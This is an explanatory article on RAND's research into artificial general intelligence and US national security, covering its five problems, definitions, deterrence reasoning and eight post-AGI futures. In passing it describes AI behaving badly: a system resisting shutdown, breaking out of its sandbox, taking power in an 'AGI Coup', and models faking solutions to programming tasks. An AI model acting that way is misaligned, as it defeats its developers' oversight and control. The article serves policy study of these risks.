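# RAND's scenarios, exercises and strategy papers on the emergence of artificial general intelligence

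## RAND and its research on artificial general intelligence

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that studies public policy and advises governments. Since 2023, some of its researchers have worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and on how its arrival could affect US national security. They have published a list of five national security problems, a set of geopolitical futures, reports on crisis exercises, game-theoretic models of a race with China, and several strategy papers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, a write-up of exercises that ran until May 2026, still describes AGI as hypothetical.

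The organisation began in 1946 as Project RAND, backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND says its best-known achievements include early contributions to computing and the theories of deterrence that helped American leaders through the Cold War. Its sponsors now include US federal agencies, state and local governments, allied governments, universities, foundations and private companies. RAND also operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government and advise its leaders. RAND publishes most of its research for free, but some of it is classified.

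Clients and grantmakers largely decide what RAND studies, but RAND began its AGI work on its own initiative, as it sometimes does with questions too new or too urgent for a client to commission. The work fit the priorities Jason Matheny brought when he became president and chief executive in the summer of 2022. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) includes preventing technological disaster in his short list.

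Matan Chorev directs Global and Emerging Risks, the RAND division that houses the AGI work. In an interview published by RAND, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he compares the present with RAND's first years, when the implications of nuclear weapons were unclear and policymakers needed new strategies and doctrines. The comparison is only partly apt. Project RAND started a year after the first atomic bombs fell, so its analysts were studying a weapon that existed and that their own government owned, whereas AGI is still hypothetical and private companies are leading the attempt to build it.

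### From one paper to a research centre

The first paper in the chronology, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), appeared on 3 November 2023 and considered how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations. It presented technologists, policymakers and scholars with a few short scenarios of who might control AI development and invited their criticism. It mentioned AGI only in passing, as something governments should prepare for.

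In December 2023 RAND launched the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. Jim Mitre, who had earlier helped the Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office, and Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, wrote its founding statement, *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. The statement describes a group of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts who were expected to disagree with one another.

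In February 2025 the same two men published their list of five hard national security problems. On 25 March Mitre presented the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Armed Services in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

The initiative was at first part of a larger unit, the Technology and Security Policy Center. It was still listed there in September 2025 in the credits of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that the initiative commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. On 20 October RAND published *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), a paper on a strategy game about states that acquire AGI, and credited it to a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence.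 The initiative therefore seems to have become a centre around autumn 2025, though the two names overlapped for a while. The Technology and Security Policy Center has since become part of the foundation for a sister centre, which RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes as working on subjects such as AI security, computing power and biological risk.

Predd now directs the AGI centre, according to RAND. In January, RAND (2026) announced the appointment of Mitre, who had run the whole division, as its chief research officer. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run "hundreds" of crisis simulations.

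### The founding question

Mitre and Predd sum up the programme in one question: "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" They consider AGI a technically credible possibility but do not claim that it is coming, and they leave open the date, the technical route and the consequences. In a RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre was asked for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years and said he did not know.

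Mitre and Predd argue for working on the question anyway. If the government prepares for AGI and none arrives, it has wasted some money and some analysts' time. They think a prudent planner accepts that risk because the opposite mistake is much worse, since a country that wrongly assumes AGI will not arrive is "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

Another reason, Mitre thinks, is that technologists who warn about their own models are a little out of their depth on national security, while many security specialists have not kept up with the technology. RAND could give the two groups a common starting point.

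Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect the effects of AGI to be so large, and their form so hard to foresee, that US government policy will probably evolve mainly through crises and specific incidents rather than be made in advance. The useful preparation is then to write contingency plans early. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of the centre's work that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it.

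The case for preparing is good as far as it goes. It needs no estimate of when AGI will arrive, only the premise that the chance is not negligible, which few people who followed the field would have rejected by 2025. But it doesn't establish how much preparation is enough. Someone who accepts every step could conclude that the government needs a dozen good analysts or an enormous crash programme. The centre is interested in "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a given risk materialises. That reasoning supports the cheap measures, but the expensive ones remain a matter of judgement. RAND's magazine-length piece *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) suggests that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will seem self-evident in hindsight. That may well be true, but it gives officials little help in identifying those ideas today.

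### Deep uncertainty, scenarios and forecasts

RAND faces what planners call deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. An insurer who prices fire cover does not know which houses will burn, but can work out a rate from decades of claims. There are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate probabilities, and specialists disagree about what would produce it and what would follow.

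This is why so much of the work uses scenarios, which describe possible futures that planners use to test their plans. Unlike a forecast, which might give a 30 per cent chance of AGI by a certain year, a scenario doesn't need a probability. A hospital can rehearse for a train crash without estimating how likely one is this year, and may find that it has too few ambulances.

Researchers cannot score a scenario for accuracy afterwards as they would a forecast, and a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is. RAND describes rogue AI agents attacking the power supply to explore what the government would need in such a case, not to estimate how likely it is. RAND has a separate Forecasting Initiative in the same division.

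### What counts as AGI

RAND has no single definition of AGI. Smith and colleagues note that people outside RAND disagree too: some mean AI that can perform every intellectual task a human can, at human level or better, while others emphasize how quickly such a system could reach superhuman ability. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, combined elements of both definitions in a podcast about *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND strategy for the transition to AGI.

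An example shows why the wording matters. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could supply the equivalent of 1 million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Suppose, beyond what he described, that the model also drafts contracts, proves theorems and analyses intelligence reports as well as a professional does, but fails at most work that takes physical skill or months of dealing with the same people. Suppose too that human researchers still do most of the work of designing its successor.

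| Where the definition appears | What AGI must be able to do | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre, Senate testimony | Show human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks | Yes |
| RAND, paper on the game Tsunami | Equal humans across most, if not all, domains | No: whole domains are missing |
| RAND, podcast with Mueller | Equal or beat humans at a fairly wide range of functions, and do a lot of self-improvement with minimal human involvement | Not yet: it has the range, but people still do the improving |

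Three officials could thus read the same test results and disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Mueller argues that this hardly matters. He says he and his co-author are "not particularly wedded" to one definition, because most of their argument applies to any future AI with similar capabilities. This is sensible for planning, since a million expert programmers would upset the balance between cyber attack and cyber defence whatever they were called. It works less well for claims about who reaches AGI first, which depend on an identifiable threshold, and Mitre and Predd themselves call the threshold "potentially unknowable".

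Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a stronger notion: AI that far outperforms humans in every field. The system in the example would not come close.

### Four terms for the dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system acts in ways its designers or operators did not intend. The million-programmer model, told to find the weak points in one company's network, might also break into a supplier's network because that is quicker. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Mitre treats it as the extreme case of misalignment and explains that a system pursuing an objective has a reason to resist being turned off, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. A misaligned system can still be under control, as it would be if the operator noticed the break-in at the supplier and stopped the model.

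The other two terms concern states. A first-mover advantage is a benefit to whoever gets AGI first that followers cannot quickly cancel. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can no longer strike back by the same means. A six-month lead is worth little if the rival catches up in the seventh month and the leader has done nothing irreversible in between. Whether AGI would confer such an advantage is an open question, and Mitre's own testimony includes a reason for doubt: he tells the senators that, historically, being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more to military power than making the breakthrough first.

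Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states see no gain in striking first or rapidly building up arms. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each nuclear superpower could expect the other to survive a first strike and retaliate. Belief in a first-mover advantage can damage stability even if it is false, because a government that expects to lose everything when its rival gets AGI has a motive to act before that happens. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from this worry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found some sign of the effect in RAND's exercises, reporting in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The behavior of people in a two-hour exercise is weak evidence about real governments,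 but it is consistent with the theory.

### Kinds of publication and the checks on them

RAND's AGI publications look much alike, but readers should not give them equal weight, because the checking they receive depends partly on the series. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and took their present form in 2022, apply across the organisation. They require authors to report their assumptions, methods, limitations and sources of support, and to base their recommendations on their findings. RAND's *Research Integrity* adds staff training and project screening against conflicts of interest.

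Research reports receive the most scrutiny of RAND's publications, and RAND states that all of them undergo rigorous peer review. The series includes the accounts of the crisis exercises and *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a 102-page study in which Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue for a European preparedness plan. The review process differs somewhat from that of an academic journal, since the two reviewers whom Smith and colleagues thank are RAND colleagues. Reviewers of an exercise report can judge whether it describes the discussion fairly and draws reasonable lessons from it, but their approval does not make the scenario any more probable.

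RAND publishes much of its strategic argument about AGI as Expert Insights papers, which it describes as presenting "perspectives on timely policy issues". These include the papers on the five problems, geopolitics (2023) and the AGI Rideout strategy, as well as *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, in which Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised debate towards concrete strategies. RAND's general quality process covers its research products, but the notice on Expert Insights papers, unlike the one on research reports, does not mention peer review. The papers are best read as arguments by informed people and judged on their reasoning.

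A working paper generally circulates before formal review. Predd used the format in 2025 for "Riding the Coming Wave", which calls for contingency plans. Testimony records what a RAND employee told a legislature or commission. Mitre's testimony carries a notice that the opinions are his alone and that the text is not a research publication, although he drew it from the paper on the five problems. RAND staff also write for outside outlets, and the centre runs a Substack newsletter that Mitre and Predd describe as an experiment in sharing insights, hypotheses and ideas.

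The centre funds its work with gifts and RAND's operating income. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* names Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Coefficient Giving among the donors. RAND says donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

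## The five national security problems

Mitre and Predd wrote their February 2025 list of five problems for strategists who face deep uncertainty about AGI. AGI might give its first owner a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between states, help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction, or produce artificial entities that act on their own. The pursuit of AGI might also make conflict between states more likely, whatever the technology turns out to do.

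When Mitre took the list to the Senate a month later, the Department of Defense was beginning work on a new National Defense Strategy. He offered the five problems as a rubric for judging how well that strategy dealt with AGI. He said that each might happen but gave no probabilities. The easiest way to assess the list is therefore to treat each problem as a chain of cause and effect and ask what would have to be true for it to hold.

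### A million programmers on demand

Mitre's thought experiment about a model that does the work of a million elite programmers shows how one system could raise all five problems. A military commander could use it to find flaws in an enemy's networks. A defence ministry could have it rebuild its supply and planning software, which would change how its forces fight. A criminal with access could have it write malware. The model itself might start pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, with the skill to break into other people's computers. A rival government that read the announcement but couldn't verify it would have to decide whether waiting was too risky.

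Mitre concluded more narrowly that such a model could badly disrupt the balance between cyber attack and defence. He did not say which side would gain, and the answer isn't obvious, because a programmer who can find a flaw can often repair it too. In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon similarly thinks that if both sides have equally capable systems, better defence may offset better attack, so the net effect is unclear. The dangerous case is one in which only one country can find and close every hole in its own systems while disabling an enemy's command networks. Fearon accepts that this could greatly strengthen an ordinary military attack, at least for a while, but he does not know whether it is realistic.

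One country might not keep a million programmers to itself for long. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. If a rival stole a model, computing power would be the main limit on what it could do with it.

A model that takes over a simulated company network without help in an evaluation has shown skill at attack. A developer that puts its own model in the highest risk category for cyber capability is judging the same skill. Neither the test result nor the rating shows what would happen on a military network whose defenders are watching for intruders and can disconnect it, or whether the victim could still hit back. Mitre said in a talk in June 2025 that no wonder weapon yet existed. Any later progress in hacking makes the million programmers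 more plausible, but a wonder weapon also depends on several other conditions.

### Decisive weapons

In his testimony, Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to retaliate in kind. He calls this a splendid first cyber strike, after the Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire any. He thinks such an advantage could upset the military balance in key regions, speed up the race and create new proliferation risks. In his June talk he gave another example, a tool that accurately predicts the outcomes of complex situations.

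Such a weapon would be decisive only if it appeared before the enemy had prepared for it, it worked the first time against systems the attacker had never been able to test it on, and the enemy had no other way to hit back.

Fearon quotes the list and criticises it at length, concentrating on the enemy's ability to retaliate. A country with a secure nuclear force can destroy some of an attacker's cities even after losing on the battlefield, so invading it is very dangerous however good the attacker's other weapons are. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting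 a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the one with the better army.

AGI would undo this only if it allowed a country to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligent systems. A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, which requires thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 per cent. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, so a leader would have no good way to learn the true odds. Defenders also have many possible countermeasures, such as disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, deploying decoys or choosing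 their moves at random. They could even smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

The limits on prediction also weaken Mitre's other example. Fearon argues that no system could predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Better simulations might still help military planners, but they could hardly tell whether the forecasts had improved without real test data.

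Fearon makes a strong case that AGI could not make a nuclear power safe to conquer, but his case is weaker against what Mitre actually claimed. A splendid first cyber strike would disable only the enemy's means of cyber retaliation, and an advantage in one region would not necessarily threaten any great power's survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he thinks the United States could protect its missiles there on the same principles that protect its nuclear forces. He also accepts that AGI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. Wonder weapons therefore remain a serious problem for regional wars, but are a much less convincing reason to fear that one country will dominate the world.

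### Shifts in national power

AGI could also change the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Mitre thinks it could alter the basic contests of warfare as US, allied and rival militaries all adopt it widely. One is the contest between hiding and finding. AGI could help the finder by picking out a submarine from many faint sensor readings, or help the hider by designing convincing decoys. It could also change whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders do better to direct forces from the centre or leave decisions to units in the field. Countries that handle these changes well could gain much more influence.

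In this problem, adopting AGI effectively matters more than inventing it. Suppose one country builds AGI first, but its armed forces take five years to approve the software, retrain officers and rewrite their procedures. A rival gets a similar system a year later and needs only two years for the same work. The rival then has a transformed military two years before the first country does.

Mitre bases the general claim on the work of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has studied how military innovations spread. Fearon gives a recent example. Early use of military drones, which were invented elsewhere, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He says adoption is slow because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the most important military effects of AGI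 may come from using it to make a country's defence industry far more efficient. Success would probably depend more on government and society than on the AGI.

Others also separate invention from adoption. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than specific weapons. In a paper on managing AI risk, RAND describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon, in which developing AGI is a different event from using AI in the military or adopting it across the economy.

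The shifts would matter as much as Mitre suggests only if some countries adopted AGI much better than others, kept their lead, and gained influence over other states from it. Fearon doubts the last condition where nuclear powers are concerned, since no amount of economic growth would let a country safely invade one. But much international influence does not depend on invasion. A country whose economy had pulled far ahead could lend on better terms and sell cheaper weapons even if its rivals had nuclear weapons.

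### Weapons for non-experts and systems with their own aims

Mitre imagines AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon and puts it in context for someone without training. More people would then know how to make one. He grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but says advances in related fields are making the practical work easier. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as explain them, may do some of that work.

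How much the mentor helps depends on what was stopping people before. Mitre's example is malware, where the gap between knowing how to make a weapon and having one is smallest, because working code is the weapon. A chemical or biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and a way to deliver it. Fearon thinks that large-scale manufacture and delivery may have been an important obstacle for terrorist groups, partly because the authorities can detect them more easily. A pathogen that spreads by itself could get around that obstacle. Fearon writes that if AGI allowed anyone to design and release one, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

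Fearon wants policymakers to give this problem more attention. He worries slightly more about individuals and small groups than about governments, because the threat of retaliation can restrain governments and they also have to keep their own populations from getting sick. He would widen the problem to include mass subversion, in which small groups use AI to run propaganda campaigns that make people distrust their government and one another. The addition is reasonable, although propaganda does its damage gradually and would probably require quite different defences from those used against a pathogen.

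An artificial entity could do harm with no enemy involved, whereas malicious mentors and wonder weapons need someone who wants to use them. Mitre describes an AGI that programs well enough to "break out of the box", the closed computer environment in which its developers keep it, and then acts across the internet. It might then cause harm through misalignment and, in the extreme case, people could lose control of it. For that to happen, the system must pursue aims over a long period, keep running on computers that its developers do not control, and be hard to find or shut down there. A system with great skill but no lasting aims would be dangerous mainly because of how people might use it.

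The contributors to RAND's collection differ over this problem. Fearon says he has no considered view on it. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI takes control of military forces on a large scale and starts wars on its own, which he considers unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Brundage is more worried. He notes that developers now train models partly by trial and error, and that the models sometimes produce something people are likely to accept as a solution to a programming problem instead of solving it. He thinks researchers know how to build ever smarter systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably. A faked solution is far from an escape, but it shows that a model's behaviour can already depart from what its developers wanted, which is the first step in Mitre's chain.

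### Instability without AGI

The instability problem concerns what governments and companies do on the way to AGI. Tensions rise as each tries to get there first, and the competition may cause the conflict it was meant to deter. Mitre argues that governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible and whether it would give a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology.

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI, and that it would lose *L* if this happened. Attacking the rival's data centres would stop the programme with probability *q* and lead to losses of *C*, including from any retaliation. The government expects to gain from attacking when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *q* is one half, it expects to gain whenever it puts *p* above 40 per cent. Because *p*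 is only the government's estimate, it could start a war even if the rival was not close to AGI, or if AGI was impossible.

Mueller works from the same premise and argues that the race can cause a war only if AI gives some leader a motive to attack and that leader then decides attacking is a good idea. He divides the ways of influencing that decision into protecting the target, threatening to respond, and offering reassurance or rewards. In the calculation above, protection lowers *q*, while a threat raises *C*. Reassurance can lower *p*, and a reward gives the government more to lose by attacking. Threats work poorly against sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace. Mueller also warns that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking US AI development. They could be content to let American companies go first and then follow quickly.

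Governments would struggle to correct one another's false beliefs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race between the United States and China into four phases, according to whether each country is pursuing AGI, is close to it or has it. It adds that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is not a distinct event and outsiders cannot observe it. Inspections would not easily solve this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to RAND's collection, point out that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets.

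Of the five problems, instability depends least on what the technology can do. It is enough for some leaders to believe that there is a large first-mover advantage and that an attack would work. The second belief is harder to hold, which may be why Mitre and Mueller co-wrote a 2025 article titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

### Faster development as a test case

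A government can use the list as a rubric by asking how a proposed policy, such as speeding up US development of AGI, would affect each problem.

Supporters of a faster US programme would probably start with wonder weapons. If a decisive weapon is possible, moving faster makes it more likely that the United States will have it first, or at least know what to defend against. The gain shrinks if China can steal the model, because US spending then speeds up China's work as well. The benefit for national power is also smaller than it seems. A better model does not by itself shorten the years that approval and retraining take, and engineers building the next model are not available to help people use the current one.

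Speed worsens the dangers from non-experts and from artificial entities, mainly by leaving less time for testing. Brundage reported in 2025 that AI companies typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. With less testing, a company is more likely to release a model that will help someone make a weapon, and its staff are less likely to notice that the model has aims of its own.

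The experts disagree about stability. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in RAND's collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because companies and countries in a hurry are tempted to cut corners. A government that believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may also feel it has to strike first.

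Kreps supports fast development only if it is fairly open. She assumes governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and computing power in use, and she admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A secret crash programme would shorten the wait but make it more frightening. Her reliance on openness is the weak point in her argument, since a government that races because it fears a rival has little reason to show that rival its progress. Mitre, Predd and their fellow editors raise the same doubt in the introduction to the collection.

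Openness that reassures rival governments may also supply non-experts with a malicious mentor. Kreps welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make a trained model work, because outsiders can then check what the models can do. But anyone can download such a model and try to strip out its safeguards. Keeping models inside secure laboratories makes them harder for terrorists and thieves to obtain, though it also leaves rival governments unsure what they can do.

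Mitre warned in his June talk that progress on one problem could undermine progress on another, and one of his own proposals is an example. In a video published with the testimony, he urges the government to look for routes to a wonder weapon and to give military operators the computing power and networks to experiment with AI. This is sensible preparation against surprise, but officials in Beijing would also learn that the US military was searching for a decisive weapon, and their estimate of *p* would rise.

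The rubric does not settle whether to adopt a policy that helps with wonder weapons but makes attacks by non-experts more likely. This depends on how probable and how bad each outcome is, and the list includes neither. RAND has modelled the same trade-off mathematically. In its model of the race, the benefit of moving first favours acceleration, while uncontrolled AGI, misuse by non-experts and conflict between great powers weigh against it. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy aims to prevent a strategic disaster at whatever pace AGI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

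### Overlaps and omissions

The five problems overlap, so an analyst cannot simply add up their risks. Fear of a rival's wonder weapon drives much of the instability, so proof that such weapons were impossible would reduce both dangers, provided that leaders believed it. Wonder weapons also overlap with shifts in power. Mitre's testimony tied those shifts to how well a country adopts AGI, but in his June talk, according to his hosts' summary, he said that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage by adopting it first. The same hacking skill can be a decisive weapon for a state and a source of malware for a criminal. These overlaps do little harm in a checklist meant to stop planners forgetting things, but they would mislead anyone who judged a policy by counting how many problems it improved.

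Mitre numbers the problems without ranking them, but Fearon gives some priority over others. Fearon considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, and he wants more work on non-experts and, to some extent, on instability. He also objects to the habit of assuming that AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow. If it could, he argues, no policy could protect anyone, and the only rational course would be to try to destroy all AGI research immediately. He adds that racing would make little sense even then, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

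That last point shows the list's largest omission. The list covers threats to the United States and to peace between states, but not what AGI would allow an American president, general or company head to do to other Americans. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which such leaders create a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, and loyal AI systems would weaken that check. Moving all US AGI development into one secret government project might help with wonder weapons and with keeping models away from non-experts, but also make a coup easier. An official who assessed that policy against the five problems would have nowhere to record that risk.

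Mass unemployment is not one of the five problems either. It could be included indirectly under systemic shifts, which Mitre says countries must manage as well as exploit, because a government facing millions of newly unemployed people might manage such a shift badly. RAND has studied economic and societal effects in separate exercises. The editors acknowledge in the introduction to the 2025 collection that AGI could profoundly affect economic and institutional stability without leading to conflict between states. An official who used only the five problems could easily miss that possibility.

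Mitre, Predd and the other editors also respond to Fearon in that introduction. They praise his chapter as "a powerful work of strategic sobriety" and do not defend wonder weapons or systemic shifts against it. They ask instead how states will behave if Fearon is right but governments believe in the power of AGI anyway. This concedes a good deal, since their argument then depends more on what leaders think AGI could do than on what it could do. In their 2026 paper, Predd and colleagues link instability with the danger from artificial entities. They argue that people can build a world in which they live alongside AI and keep meaningful control of their lives only if competing powers are stable enough to allow it.

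## Eight geopolitical futures after AGI

The list of five problems leaves open who would hold power once AGI existed. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published in July, addresses that question with eight short stories about the world after AGI. The authors assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Depending on the story, the United States, China, many smaller actors or the AI systems themselves gain the most.

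### From four scenarios to eight

Four of the seven authors had also worked on RAND's 2023 paper about AI and geopolitics, whose four scenarios differed in who controlled AI development. In one, lightly regulated American companies stayed in charge. In another, the US government took over computing resources, data centres and talent, much as it had run the Manhattan Project. In a third, Chinese organisations announced a breakthrough that surprised the world, and in the last, an international consortium of governments, companies and universities developed AI.

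The experts who discussed these scenarios with Pavel and colleagues in 2023 agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. It might still do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons. Pavel and colleagues also suggested that AI could become a geopolitical actor with motives of its own. These ideas all reappear in the eight futures from 2025. In one, the US government controls AGI. In another, China wins through adoption rather than invention, and in a third, AI systems take power.

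The authors seem to have changed their minds about export controls. In 2023 they thought that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control and that policies aimed only at denying it to others would fail. By 2025 they thought controls on advanced chips could affect how many actors are able to build AGI, and several of the eight futures depend on such controls working.

To write the new scenarios, Pavel and colleagues searched the academic literature on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory, so they added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted a smaller set of futures and showed it to AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, in 26 interviews of about an hour each. The drafts were divided by whether governance of AGI succeeded. In the successes, people either kept AGI under control and enjoyed a "New Renaissance"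 of discovery or stopped its development. In the failures, AI became dominant, one country or alliance kept AGI for itself, or armed groups and other non-state actors used it to create chaos. The interviewers asked which future was most likely, which was preferable and what was missing. The team used the answers and further reading to produce the final eight, organised by how centralised AGI development is.

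The eight futures were chosen for their impact, not their probability. This is reasonable up to a point, since a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad, in expectation, as ten certain deaths. But that comparison needs a probability, and the report gives none. It doesn't even include how many interviewees thought each future most likely, which would at least have shown whether most of the experts found any of the eight far-fetched.

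The authors also do not claim to cover every possible future, and they warn that any of their assumptions may prove false. They interviewed mainly AI experts, so they acknowledge that the scenarios may overemphasise technical matters and leave out whatever those experts overlooked. Specialists in Chinese politics, for instance, might have written more than one story about how Beijing would make decisions.

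### Assumption-based planning

Each future comes with a list of the assumptions behind it, an idea the authors took from an older RAND method. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes that method, which RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating current trends. That worked tolerably well while the world was stable, but trends lose their predictive power in very uncertain times. Dewar and his colleagues proposed starting instead with the assumptions behind a plan.

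The method has five steps, illustrated here with a plan to stay ahead in AI by keeping advanced chips out of China. Planners first identify an assumption whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly, in this case that China cannot make or buy enough good chips. They then ask what could plausibly make the assumption fail within the period of the plan, such as progress by Chinese manufacturers. Next they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption weakening. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be one. They also look for shaping actions to protect the assumption, such as persuading allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Finally, they look for hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as strengthening American networks against an opponent with equally good AI.

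Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by inventing a plausible world in which an assumption has already failed and working out what one would wish to have done. The eight futures resemble these invented worlds but are not attached to any plan. Pavel and colleagues identify assumptions and say the method helped them draw out signposts, but they list no events or thresholds for officials to watch and propose no shaping or hedging actions.

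This may be because they had no plan to test. Dewar and his colleagues meant the method for improving existing plans, and they found it more useful on mature ones, since a tentative plan reveals few of the planners' trade-offs. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, his later book on the method, Dewar adds that the exercise aims to confront uncertainty honestly and is not driven by a plan's chance of success. Pavel and colleagues share that aim, but an official who wants to use their report has to supply the plan and the signposts.

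### The table of futures

The report sorts the eight futures by two questions: how many actors develop AGI, and who is stronger afterwards than before.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | AGI development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely (decentralised)** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
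| **One actor leads (centralised)** | The New '90s (US leadership) | Authoritarian Advantage (Chinese dominance) | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The authors considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally at the expense of everyone else. They did not give it a column because they thought such gains usually favour one side.

### When several actors build AGI

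The authors think the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" is close to what many policymakers and technologists hope for. Laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but it helps defenders as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and together restrict China's and Russia's access to the chips and data they need, and the gap between the two sides widens.

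The scenario depends on a technical lead turning into lasting power. Pavel and colleagues admit that this is unclear, because a country close behind may get most of the benefits. Allies would also have to cooperate, since the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain, and one government with different interests could undermine the restrictions. American companies would have to earn enough from AI to keep investing in it, or the government would have to pay.

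In Cold War 2, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, although each tries to stop the other from getting the means to build it. Both put it into drones, submarines and cyber weapons and press other countries to adopt their systems. They confront each other over Taiwan and have little room to cooperate on safety. The authors count this as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its clear advantage.

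This future depends on AGI being expensive enough to exclude everyone except large companies and states, but still affordable for China. If the price collapsed, many more actors would enter, and effective export controls would push China out. The authors suggest that openness about AI development and unofficial talks between experts, known as Track Two diplomacy, could reduce the risk of war even while the rivalry continued.

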